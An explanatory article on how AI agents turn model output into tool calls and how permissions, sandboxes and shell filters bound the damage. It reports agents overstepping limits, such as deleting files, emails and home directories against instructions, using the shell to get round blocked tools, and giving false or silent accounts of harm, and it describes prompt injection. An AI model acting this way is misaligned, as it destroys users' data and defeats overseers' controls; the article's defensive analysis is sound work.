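# How an AI agent's output sets off tools and other agents, and how their permissions decide the damage

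## How a model's text becomes an action

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, decides which software to run and acts on the results. A language model on its own only produces text. In a chatbot, a person reads that text and decides what to do about it, whereas in an agent, other software reads it first and turns parts of it into database changes, saved files, sent emails or instructions to other agents. The damage from a wrong step depends heavily on what that software can do.

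An agent's tools are the functions it can call, such as a web search, a file writer, a database writer or a shell, which is a program that carries out typed commands on a computer. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into the model, its tools and its context, which is the running record of instructions, calls and results that the model receives as input at every step. Ordinary software, usually called the harness, connects these parts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The harness builds the model's input, processes its answers, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress, without a person steering each step.

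### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' messages and has two tools. `write_database` takes a statement in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases, and runs it on the shop's records of customers, orders and stock. `write_file` takes a file name and some text and saves the text on the shop's server, where staff pick up letters and packing notes. A customer writes that she has moved and wants order 4417 sent to 12 Mill Lane.

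The harness first assembles the model's input: the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool. Each description has a name, a sentence or two on what the tool is for, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions enter the model's instructions as text, in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives the schema and later the result, but never the code that runs in between. If the shop's developers forgot to mention that the orders table also holds archived orders, the model has no other source for that fact until a result comes back.

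The model now generates its output, which can be a reply to the customer or a tool call, that is, structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments:

```json
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "write_database",
  "input": {
    "statement": "UPDATE orders SET address = '12 Mill Lane' WHERE order_id = 4417"
  }
}
```

The fields, as listed in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, are an identifier used later to match the result to the call, the tool's name, and the input. The order has not changed yet. The harness parses the text, finds the function with that name and passes it the input. The function connects to the database with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to another system what its holder may do. The shop's developers stored this credential when they built the assistant, and every call uses it. The database accepts the credential, runs the statement and returns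 a message that one row has changed.

The harness appends that message to the context and sends the model the original input, the call and its result. The model may then call `write_file` to write a new packing note, or it may tell the customer that the change is done. Anthropic describes this cycle as a loop that continues while the model's responses end in tool calls and stops at a final answer, a length limit or a refusal. A response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will.

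In one common variation, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers for tools such as web search and code execution. The application then usually receives its first response after the calls have run, so its developers cannot add their own check between a call and its effect.

### The model proposes, the harness executes

Anthropic tells developers that the model "never runs anything on its own," and much security thinking about agents starts from that fact. Aalto University's course text *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* counts this separation between the model and the application around it among the main safeguards in such systems, because the application, or harness, checks whether a call is valid before running anything. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) recommend treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation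 before execution. How much protection the separation gives depends on what the harness checks, and the simplest harness runs any call that is well formed.

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a separate program, called a server, publishes a list of tools and runs calls to them. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers counted nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to validate all inputs and control access, but only recommends that a human be able to deny a call. It also recommends that harnesses pass a tool's error messages to the model so that the model can adjust the arguments and try again.

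This kind of validation catches a missing argument or a nonexistent tool name, but not a wrong order number. If the model writes 4471 where the customer wrote 4417, the statement is still valid, the database changes a stranger's address, and the result again reports one changed row. The customer's message would reveal the error, but it stays in the model's context, and the database writer receives only the statement. A call based on a misreading has the same form as one based on good judgement or an attacker's trick. The tool carries out the call with its own permissions, meaning everything its credentials technically allow it to do, whether or not the task needs it.

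Developers can reduce the model's opportunities for error by giving it fewer arguments to fill in. OpenAI advises them not to have the model supply any argument the application already knows. It gives the example of a refund function that takes no order number from the model because the developer's code supplies it. If the customer had opened the conversation from her order page, the shop could have done the same, and the model could not have put 4471 in the call. The MCP specification page gives an example of the opposite design, a tool named `execute_sql` with a free-text argument that holds whatever query the model writes. The shop's database writer follows this second design.

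### When the tool is another agent

A call can also go to another agent. An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task and decides which agent acts next, and the agents it calls are its sub-agents. Suppose the shop adds an orchestrator that works through each morning's complaints, with the assistant as one of its sub-agents. The orchestrator's model writes a call that names the assistant and includes a message, such as "correct the address on order 4417", and the orchestrator's harness delivers the message to the assistant.

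For the calling agent, sending a message to another agent is much like calling a tool. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list messages between agents among an agent's common tools, alongside file access and databases. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize this similarity in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. They write a tool call as (*a*, *t*, *args*), where agent *a* invokes tool *t* with arguments *args*, and a message as (*a*₁, *a*₂, *msg*), where agent *a*₁ sends *msg* to agent *a*₂. Both belong to the same set of "invocation actions", Θ.

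A database-writing tool runs the statement it receives, but a sub-agent starts its own loop, with its own model, tools and credential. One message from the orchestrator may lead to a dozen calls that the orchestrator never listed. Its text can therefore lead to a change in a database that the orchestrator has no access to. The sub-agent's reply then enters the orchestrator's context as text, which can mislead the orchestrator in turn.

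The two agents can belong to different companies. In April 2025, Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for agents from different makers to exchange tasks and results. The first stable version followed in March 2026. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Other agents can read the card and delegate work to that agent "without a human brokering the handoff", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

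*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates the division of labour between MCP and A2A with a restaurant. The restaurant's agent reads the inventory system through MCP and asks a supplier's agent for an ingredient through A2A. The supplier's agent decides how to meet the request, may call several internal tools that the restaurant never sees, and may suggest a substitute if the ingredient has run out. Jones and Blount add that a developer can present a simple skill of a remote agent as an MCP tool. The calling model then receives a name, a description and a schema, as it would for a ten-line function.

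### Planted instructions and borrowed authority

An agent's context includes text from people who have no right to direct the agent. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent news, the web search returns a page with a hidden instruction to delete all files, and the agent passes the deletion command to its shell. Conventional computers guard against a similar attack by marking some memory as data, which the processor will not execute. A language model has no such division, since it computes its next output from the entire context. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), in a March post on tool labels, accept that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

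Kim and colleagues use a separate term, data injection, for planted text that doesn't give the agent an order. For example, a user asks the agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. The agent finds a forged guide and follows it, as the user asked.

An agent's permissions determine how far a planted instruction or an honest mistake can reach. The standard rule for setting them is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted on the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. The rule limits the damage from accidents as much as from attacks. To change a delivery address, the shop assistant needs permission to update only one column of one table. Kim and colleagues found that, in general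 practice, an agent can by default call any of its tools at any time, with full access to the data behind them. Security guides classify these surplus permissions as "excessive agency".

Ji and colleagues turn the rule into a test for single actions. For a user's request *q*, let *T*_q be the smallest set of actions, including their arguments, that fulfils it. Any action the agent takes outside *T*_q counts as privilege escalation. The update to order 4471 fails the test because the customer's request did not need it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can usually write down *T*_q in advance. Developers grant permissions before requests arrive, so they have to allow for a range of requests, and the permissions will be too broad for any one of them. To keep their study manageable, Ji and colleagues also assume that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to. Their definition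 does not require this assumption, so the slip with the order number still counts as privilege escalation even though no attacker was involved.

A program can also do harm with a permission it legitimately needs when someone else chooses the target. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case that gave this problem its name. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because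 the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the code correct until the compiler received its extra permission. He thought the problem was that the compiler then drew authority from both the user and that permission, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to send output there. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove a right of access to an object. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would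 have no ticket for it to give.

The shop assistant is a deputy in the same position. The customer supplies the order number and the shop supplies the credential, but the SQL statement does not show whose authority each part rests on. Even without a hidden instruction, a customer who types in someone else's order number may get a change that she could not have made herself.

### What fixes the damage of a call

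The harm a wrong call can do depends on which tool or agent it reaches, what the permissions there allow, and whether anyone can undo the effect. An MCP server can describe a tool with labels that indicate whether it only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool without labels is treated as the worst case on all four. The labels are only hints, so a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. For a guarantee, the protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing, which means running the tool in a closed-off environment.

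If the model leaves out the `WHERE` clause, which identifies the order, the database writes 12 Mill Lane into every row that the credential permits it to update. The mistake is limited to a few wrong addresses if the credential covers only this customer's orders, but it affects everyone who has bought from the shop if the credential covers the whole table.

Whether staff can put that right depends on what the shop kept and how soon they notice. If the shop made a backup the night before, staff can easily restore the old addresses, but parcels that left the warehouse in the meantime are already on their way to Mill Lane. None of the four MCP labels directly records whether an action can be undone. The label for destructive changes separates deleting or overwriting from adding. An email to a customer counts as adding, even though nobody can take it back once she has read it.

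## Why the next call is hard to predict

In ordinary software, a developer specifies which function runs under which condition, so a colleague can predict what will happen by reading the code. An agent's model instead generates each call from the context. Its output varies from run to run, it often has to infer how much a request covers, and instructions can drop out of the context or be added to it. So a shop that lets its assistant send emails can't list in advance the emails it will send.

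### The same request, different calls

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. That token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single different draw can lead the agent to call a different tool or pass different arguments. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens.

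Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much tool calls vary between runs at the usual default temperature of 1.0. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order, with an average score of 0.87, but varied the arguments more, with an average of 0.69. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered the argument score to 0.52. Of the pairs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two calls.

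Much of this variation did no harm. A contact search for "alice" works as well as one for "Alice", and argument consistency did not predict whether a run was correct. But the score counts a changed capital letter the same as a changed order number, even though the wrong order number could make a tool update the wrong database record. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also several generations old.

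An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they ran 15 models five times on each task, using temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. Computers round numbers as they add, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last decimal place can change which one the software picks. Some models also did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning.

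Newer models still vary from run to run, though how much depends on the work. Four benchmarks from the second half of 2026 allow a comparison between the tasks an agent passed at least once and those it passed on every run. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working day in a simulated organization whose other employees were also AI agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) set 507 tasks that change business databases, such as refunds and bookings. *cua-speedrun* (2026) covers tasks on a computer desktop, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) covers programming in unfamiliar code.

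| Benchmark | Model | Runs per task | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | Astra 6.2 | 3 | 79 | 47 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 401 | 241 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 360 | 231 |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 476 | 68 |
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 44 | 42 |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36 | 15 |
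| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47 | 9 |

GPT-6 Astra almost always repeated its successes on desktop tasks, but did so less than half the time on programming tasks. A steady average can hide such variation. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score from run to run but the least stable results on individual tasks, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

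A failed run may only leave the work undone, but many also take actions they shouldn't. Barres and colleagues found 32 tasks that their best agent passed on some runs and failed on others. In 16 of them, a failing run did something the task forbade. In one task, the agent plays a television programming director whose schedule change displaces an advertiser's show. On one run it did everything correctly, but on the other two it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In the database tasks, Li and colleagues found an unintended extra change in 43% of failed runs. About 85% of failed runs ended with what looked like a normal closing message, so the user had little warning from the reply.

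### How small error rates add up

If each call is right with probability *p*, and an error in one call doesn't change the chance of an error in another, a session of *n* calls is free of errors with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per call, that probability is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 for 20 calls and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 for 50. To get through 50 calls without an error 99% of the time, the agent would need to be right on about 99.98% of calls.

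Errors are often not independent, partly because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an agent never errs on four tasks out of five and is right on 95% of calls in the fifth. Its average is 99% per call. Because all its errors fall in a fifth of its tasks, its chance of completing a 50-call task without an error is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 82%, rather than the 61% it would be if errors were independent.

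The results of Li and colleagues show this clustering across whole runs. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of all attempts, and it passed 231 of the 507 tasks 20 times in a row. If every attempt had been an independent draw with a 58.3% chance of passing, the chance of passing any given task 20 times in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000, and the expected number of such tasks would have been close to zero.

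Errors also cluster within a session, because the result of a wrong call stays in the context and later calls build on it. On average across the models, about 80% of failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had succeeded. But the formula counts only error-free sessions, and a session can still end well if the model corrects its mistake.

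### Random or merely unforeseen

A call may surprise a user because the agent behaves differently each time, or because it consistently does something the user did not expect. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 of the database tasks on all 20 runs, so anyone who had tried those tasks once would have seen the failures. Kimi-K3 had nearly the same overall pass rate, 57.4%, but it passed some runs and failed others on 408 tasks, compared with 129 for GPT-6 Astra. Trying each task once is therefore much less useful for predicting what Kimi-K3 will do next than for predicting what GPT-6 Astra will do.

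Repeated trials can reveal an intermittent error. A consistent error can show up in a single trial, but only if someone thinks to test the situation that triggers it. When researchers reconstructed reported incidents and ran the same model again, it repeated most of the harmful steps.

In the television example, the premature offer appeared in two of three runs, so chance played a part. But Barres and colleagues also gave records of the runs to five models, without the list of things the agent must and must not do, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. In all 30 readings of the two runs with the offer, the models said yes, and in 19 they described the offer and approved it. The models shared a mistaken view of what the programming director could decide alone, and sampling again does little to correct such a view.

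### Limits the agent has to infer

People rarely list everything they don't want done. Someone who asks a coding agent to tidy a folder expects it to work out which files are rubbish. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test folder with two scrap files, two project files and an old settings file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the settings file.

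The researchers call an action overeager if the user's harmless request did not explicitly or implicitly authorize it, and it either changes something or reads a file previously marked as sensitive. This standard is looser than Ji and colleagues' definition of privilege escalation, which allows only the minimal set of actions, because a user would allow some unnecessary steps. The researchers used the 500 scenarios in their benchmark, Overeager-Gen, for about 7,500 runs across four products and six models. They used fixed rules, rather than another model, to judge whether each run included an overeager action.

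Qu and colleagues used a smaller set of 76 scenarios to test how much stating the limits helps. Each scenario came in two versions, identical except for a block of text headed "Scope of consent" in one of them. With Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, removing the block raised the share of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The researchers treat these increases as an upper bound because they selected the scenarios by hand. When they also varied the style of the request, the files and other features at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating the limits helps, but the 17.1-point figure probably overstates how much it would help in everyday use.

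*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same seven researchers, describes a tool that searches for situations in which agents overstep. The researchers ran four agent products with five models each, 500 times per pairing. They recorded overeager behaviour in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates from 4.8% to 57.2% across pairings. They call the result an elicitation rate. It doesn't show how often everyday tasks go wrong, because after covering 24 kinds of overeager behaviour, the tool spent its remaining runs on the situations that had triggered the most overstepping, and it added small nudges to the requests or files. It also counted any unrequested new or missing file as overeager, even if the user might have welcomed the change.

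In both studies, the software around the model mattered more than the model. *SNARE* attributes 56% of the variation to the agent product, 21% to the model and the rest to particular combinations of the two. But the safest product differed between the studies. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands had an overeager rate of 1.1% in *Overeager-Gen* and 42.8% in *SNARE*, while Claude Code had rates of 27.7% and 19.6%. The studies used different scenarios, counting rules and, for some products, settings. Either ranking could be badly wrong for another setting.

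Having the model reason for longer before it acts helps it complete required actions more than it helps it avoid forbidden ones. In the simulated workplaces of Barres and colleagues, more reasoning reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%.

### Instructions that disappear, and text that intrudes

Even a limit the user stated clearly works only while it remains in the context. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, many harnesses compact it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. A model usually writes that summary, and it can leave out important sentences, including the user's limit.

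This happened to a user of OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI assistant. The user had told the assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. During a long session, compaction dropped that instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. One case doesn't show how often this happens, although lost or ignored instructions also appear in accidents with files. The assistant had permission to delete emails throughout, so the instruction in its context was the only safeguard. If its credential had allowed it to read emails but not delete them, the delete calls would have failed.

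Text that enters an agent's context can also redirect it, as in prompt injection. This text may not exist yet when developers choose the agent's permissions, which makes the next call hard to predict. *Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues) gives the example of an agent that may read a user's email. Depending on what it encounters, the agent might use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

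Attackers also look for wording that makes a rare error likely. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a test in which attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time before the developers enforced a strict policy on tool calls. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is little help in predicting how often an agent will fail under attack.

### Can anyone quantify the risk in advance?

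Shi and colleagues argue that imperfect measurement is only part of the problem. They start from the halting problem, a classic result in computer science: no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. An agent with external memory and repeated tool calls can, in principle, carry out any computation, so predicting whether it will ever take a particular action is as hard as the halting problem.

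Their proof assumes a perfect checker that can tell whether any given agent could ever attempt a forbidden action. For any program *M* and input *w*, one can build an agent instructed to simulate *M* on *w* and to delete the whole file system if, and only if, *M* stops. The checker's result for this agent would show whether *M* stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so it cannot exist. Shi and colleagues extend the argument to checks that take the current context into account, and to any perfect filter for prompt injection. They conclude that nobody can quantify the risk before the agent runs.

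The proof rules out a perfect checker for all agents and all inputs, but the risk can still be estimated. Real sessions have a limited number of steps. Yagubyan stopped agents after ten rounds, and *cua-speedrun* set a limit of 500 steps. If the input is also finite, one could in principle check every possible session, but in practice there are far too many. Just 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10²⁵⁰ different texts. Estimating how often an agent makes a harmful call requires only a sample. If it makes none in 1,000 representative sessions, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such sessions contain one, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one in the sample.

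At 10,000 sessions a day, the 0.3% bound still allows 30 harmful ones, and it holds only if future sessions resemble the tested ones. They may not if there is a new model version, an unfamiliar task or a determined attacker. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They keep risk out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could otherwise get a good average.

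Permissions also affect how severe the damage can be, and limiting them requires no prediction. The agent in the proof can destroy the file system only if something executes its deletion command. An operating system that denies it that permission can refuse the command when it arrives, without having to determine whether *M* stops. Rashidi argues more generally that hijacking a model achieves nothing if the software that executes its calls refuses them. In the test where attackers had a 74.6% success rate, the strict policy reduced that rate to 0%, assuming they could not tamper with the enforcement itself.

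Shi and colleagues object that a check on one step can miss what a sequence of steps leads to. For example, a harmless command to list files may prepare for one that deletes them. But the deletion is also a call, and the same check refuses it. Their proposal also relies on judging the action separately from the agent's plans. It rates how destructive each action could be and compares that risk with how far the system trusts the agent's current information and intentions. The system allows the action if trust exceeds risk by a wide margin, leaves the decision to a person if the margin is narrow, and blocks the action if trust falls short.

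The objection is stronger when the agent's permissions cover every step, as they do for the email reader that extracts password-reset links. In such cases, permissions limit how much damage the agent can do, but how often it does harm within that limit still has to be measured.

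## File writers and shell commands

The shop's developers can limit the assistant's `write_file` tool to packing notes by having the harness work out the full path of each file and refuse any write outside the packing-notes folder. Suppose they later add a shell so that the assistant can also run scripts. The assistant can then use shell commands to save notes, and also to overwrite or delete any other file that its account on the server has permission to change. The harness receives each command as a string, from which it can't reliably determine which files the command will affect.

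Coding agents can usually reach files through both a file-writing tool and the shell. On a programmer's laptop, the shell runs with the programmer's own rights, so the agent can also reach family photos and saved passwords. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default protections in six coding harnesses. "Fallback" in the table means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside.

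| Harness | Built-in writes inside the project | Built-in access outside it | Default filter rules for the shell | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reads, denies writes | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writes | Denies | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
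| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Denies | 122 | Optional |

A harness can enforce rules on its built-in tools because its own code opens the file, but that code can contain mistakes. Cursor once compared protected file names case-sensitively on systems that ignore case, so text planted by an attacker could get the agent to overwrite a protected settings file by changing the capitals in its name. Checking a file's path also doesn't restrict what the agent writes to it. An agent running in Cline, another coding harness, used the built-in writer to replace all the contents of a credentials file it was allowed to change with a single line.

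Built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations, so agents need the shell to run tests, build programs and do anything else the harness's developers did not foresee. The rules on built-in tools don't apply to shell commands. When a harness blocks its file reader from opening a file, the agent can still print that file with the shell command `cat`. In one user's test, five of six models in Cursor tried shell commands to read files the user had put off limits.

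### Why a filter on command text fails

To close this gap, harnesses compare each command with a list of patterns and allow it, block it or ask the user. But many commands can have the same effect. A filter meant to stop file deletion has to catch `rm`, the usual command, as well as `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and any script that calls one of them. Codex blocked `rm` even in its full-access mode, and the agent deleted files through Python instead.

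One command can also have many effects. `find` lists files or deletes them, depending on its arguments, and `python3 setup.py` does whatever the file `setup.py` contains. Commands can be chained, so a filter that checks only the start of a line may approve `ls && rm notes.txt` because `ls` is harmless, even though the second command deletes a file. Stricter matching leads to needless permission requests. One Claude Code user had approved `find`, but the harness kept asking for permission whenever the agent passed the output of `find` to a second command.

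A command's effect can depend on something outside its text, such as the folder it runs in. In one report, a Claude Code session lost track of its current folder after the user interrupted it. The agent then ran `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current folder. The command would have been correct a moment earlier, in a build folder, but the agent ran it in the project's main folder.

The shell may also change a command before running it. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, from a company that sells sandboxes for agents, describes a case reported in November 2025. Claude Code had mistakenly created a directory whose name was a single tilde, `~`, and later tried to remove it:

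1. The agent wrote `rm -rf ~`, meaning the directory with that name.
2. In a shell, an unquoted `~` stands for the user's home directory, so the shell replaced it with a path such as `/home/anna`.
3. `rm` received only that path and deleted the user's home directory, with no sign that the agent had meant something else.

Writing `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the right directory. So would a built-in tool that passed the name straight to the operating system, because only the shell gives the tilde a special meaning. A filter could block the original command, but to protect the home directory it would also have to anticipate every other way of reaching it. In early December, another user reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which Willison (2025) also quoted. The agent had added the home directory to a list of project folders, with no oddly named directory involved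 this time.

A Cursor user's bug report, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, describes an agent on Windows that tried to delete one temporary folder. A backslash before the closing quotation mark changed how Windows read the command, and the deletion spread to the whole drive. The system log recorded about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. Afterwards the agent found that the temporary folder still existed and concluded that the clean-up had failed, although the error messages already listed folders elsewhere on the drive. In a similar Codex report, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, the command passed through two shells, and the user suspects that the folder's name was lost on the way.

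### When a folder is only a pointer

Even a correct file path can point to an unexpected location. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files. The post is gone, so the details come from news reports based on it. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well.

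The last job was to rebuild a test folder. It contained 614 junctions, which look like folders in Windows but point to other locations, in this case the developer's live files. During the clean-up, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted files in the locations they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé ...*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the agent had written the clean-up script itself.

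A filter that checked only the command to start that script would not have detected the junctions. A path check could also have failed unless it first followed each junction to its real location, because the path of every deleted file began inside the test folder. Zhong and colleagues list an earlier case in which Claude Code followed junctions and deleted folders from a user's Windows profile.

### What a file sandbox can stop

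A file sandbox restricts file access itself, whichever command causes it. If the developer had run the script in a sandbox that made the live files read-only, the operating system would have blocked the deletions, even through a junction.

Choosing a sandbox's boundary is difficult. Programs often need files outside the project, and users reported sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offers to run the blocked command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether. A sandboxed agent can still delete any project file it can write to and leak anything it can read. Cursor 2.0's sandbox let commands read the entire filesystem, and an agent printed a file containing a login token for a software registry, which put the token into the model's context.

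### 290 public reports

To find out how these protections fail in practice, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

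The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers read 100 reports by hand to define labels for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which gave the researchers a check on the first 100 and a draft for the rest. They reviewed its labels by hand and refined the definitions as they went. The paper doesn't report how often the agent's labels matched theirs, so small differences between categories mean little.

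The table shows the impact of the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row excludes reports that lacked the relevant information, and the row on users' awareness adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Aspect | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Operation | Write 44%, deletion 39%, leaked secret 17% |
| Reach | Beyond the project 42%, within it 58% |
| Agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
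| User's awareness | Noticed at once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, laborious 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

The last two figures add up to the 40% of cases in which the user could not fully recover. In one deletion, an agent copied 110 legal documents and then deleted the originals. The documents were stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage, and the local files were empty placeholders, so the copies were empty too. Recovery often depended on copies that the agent had not touched. Docker describes an agent that deleted 15 years of family photos, bypassing the Mac's Trash. The owner got them back because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

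Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports, and a report could have several. They found a failure by the harness in 218, by the model in 168 and by the user in 105.

The model's most common failure was taking a wrong action, which happened in 130 reports. In 76 of these it pursued the wrong goal, for example deleting files it had been asked to archive. In 50 it went beyond the task, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly, as with the tilde. In another 56 reports it did not follow an instruction, and in 28 of those the instruction was no longer in the model's context. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for the model to read, was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports.

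Among the harness failures, 77 reports involved using the shell to get around rules on built-in tools, 52 involved filters that missed a command's real effect, and 41 involved badly fitting sandboxes. The researchers also blamed rigid rules in 130 reports. On the user side, 80 reports involved automatic approval, including "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs everything without asking. Another 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information to decide. One Codex prompt showed only the first of several chained commands.

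The harness's lead over the model partly reflects which reports the researchers collected. Most came from GitHub, where people report problems with software. Some of the 83 weaknesses are complaints that a harness kept asking for permission after the user had chosen "allow every time", though no files were damaged. These complaints add to the harness's total but are little help in explaining what causes damage.

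### What public reports can show about frequency

The reports do not show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went without trouble. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but the difference could reflect how many people use each product, what they use it for, or how readily they post on GitHub. The 40% figure for incomplete recovery also covers only reported cases, and the share among all accidents may well be lower, since someone who loses years of photos is more likely to write about it than someone who restores a file in ten seconds. But people can't report a leak they never notice, and the 8% of cases in which the affected user remained unaware came from security researchers.

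A single credible report is enough to show that a protection can fail in a particular way. The 77 reports of agents using the shell to get around other rules show that the problem recurs across products. Similar accidents have continued with newer models. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup.

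### YoloFS: changes on trial

Built-in tools, shell commands and scripts all have to access files through the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves them. Zhong and colleagues therefore moved the checks there by building YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the real files. YoloFS records what each command does to the files instead of inferring it from the command's text.

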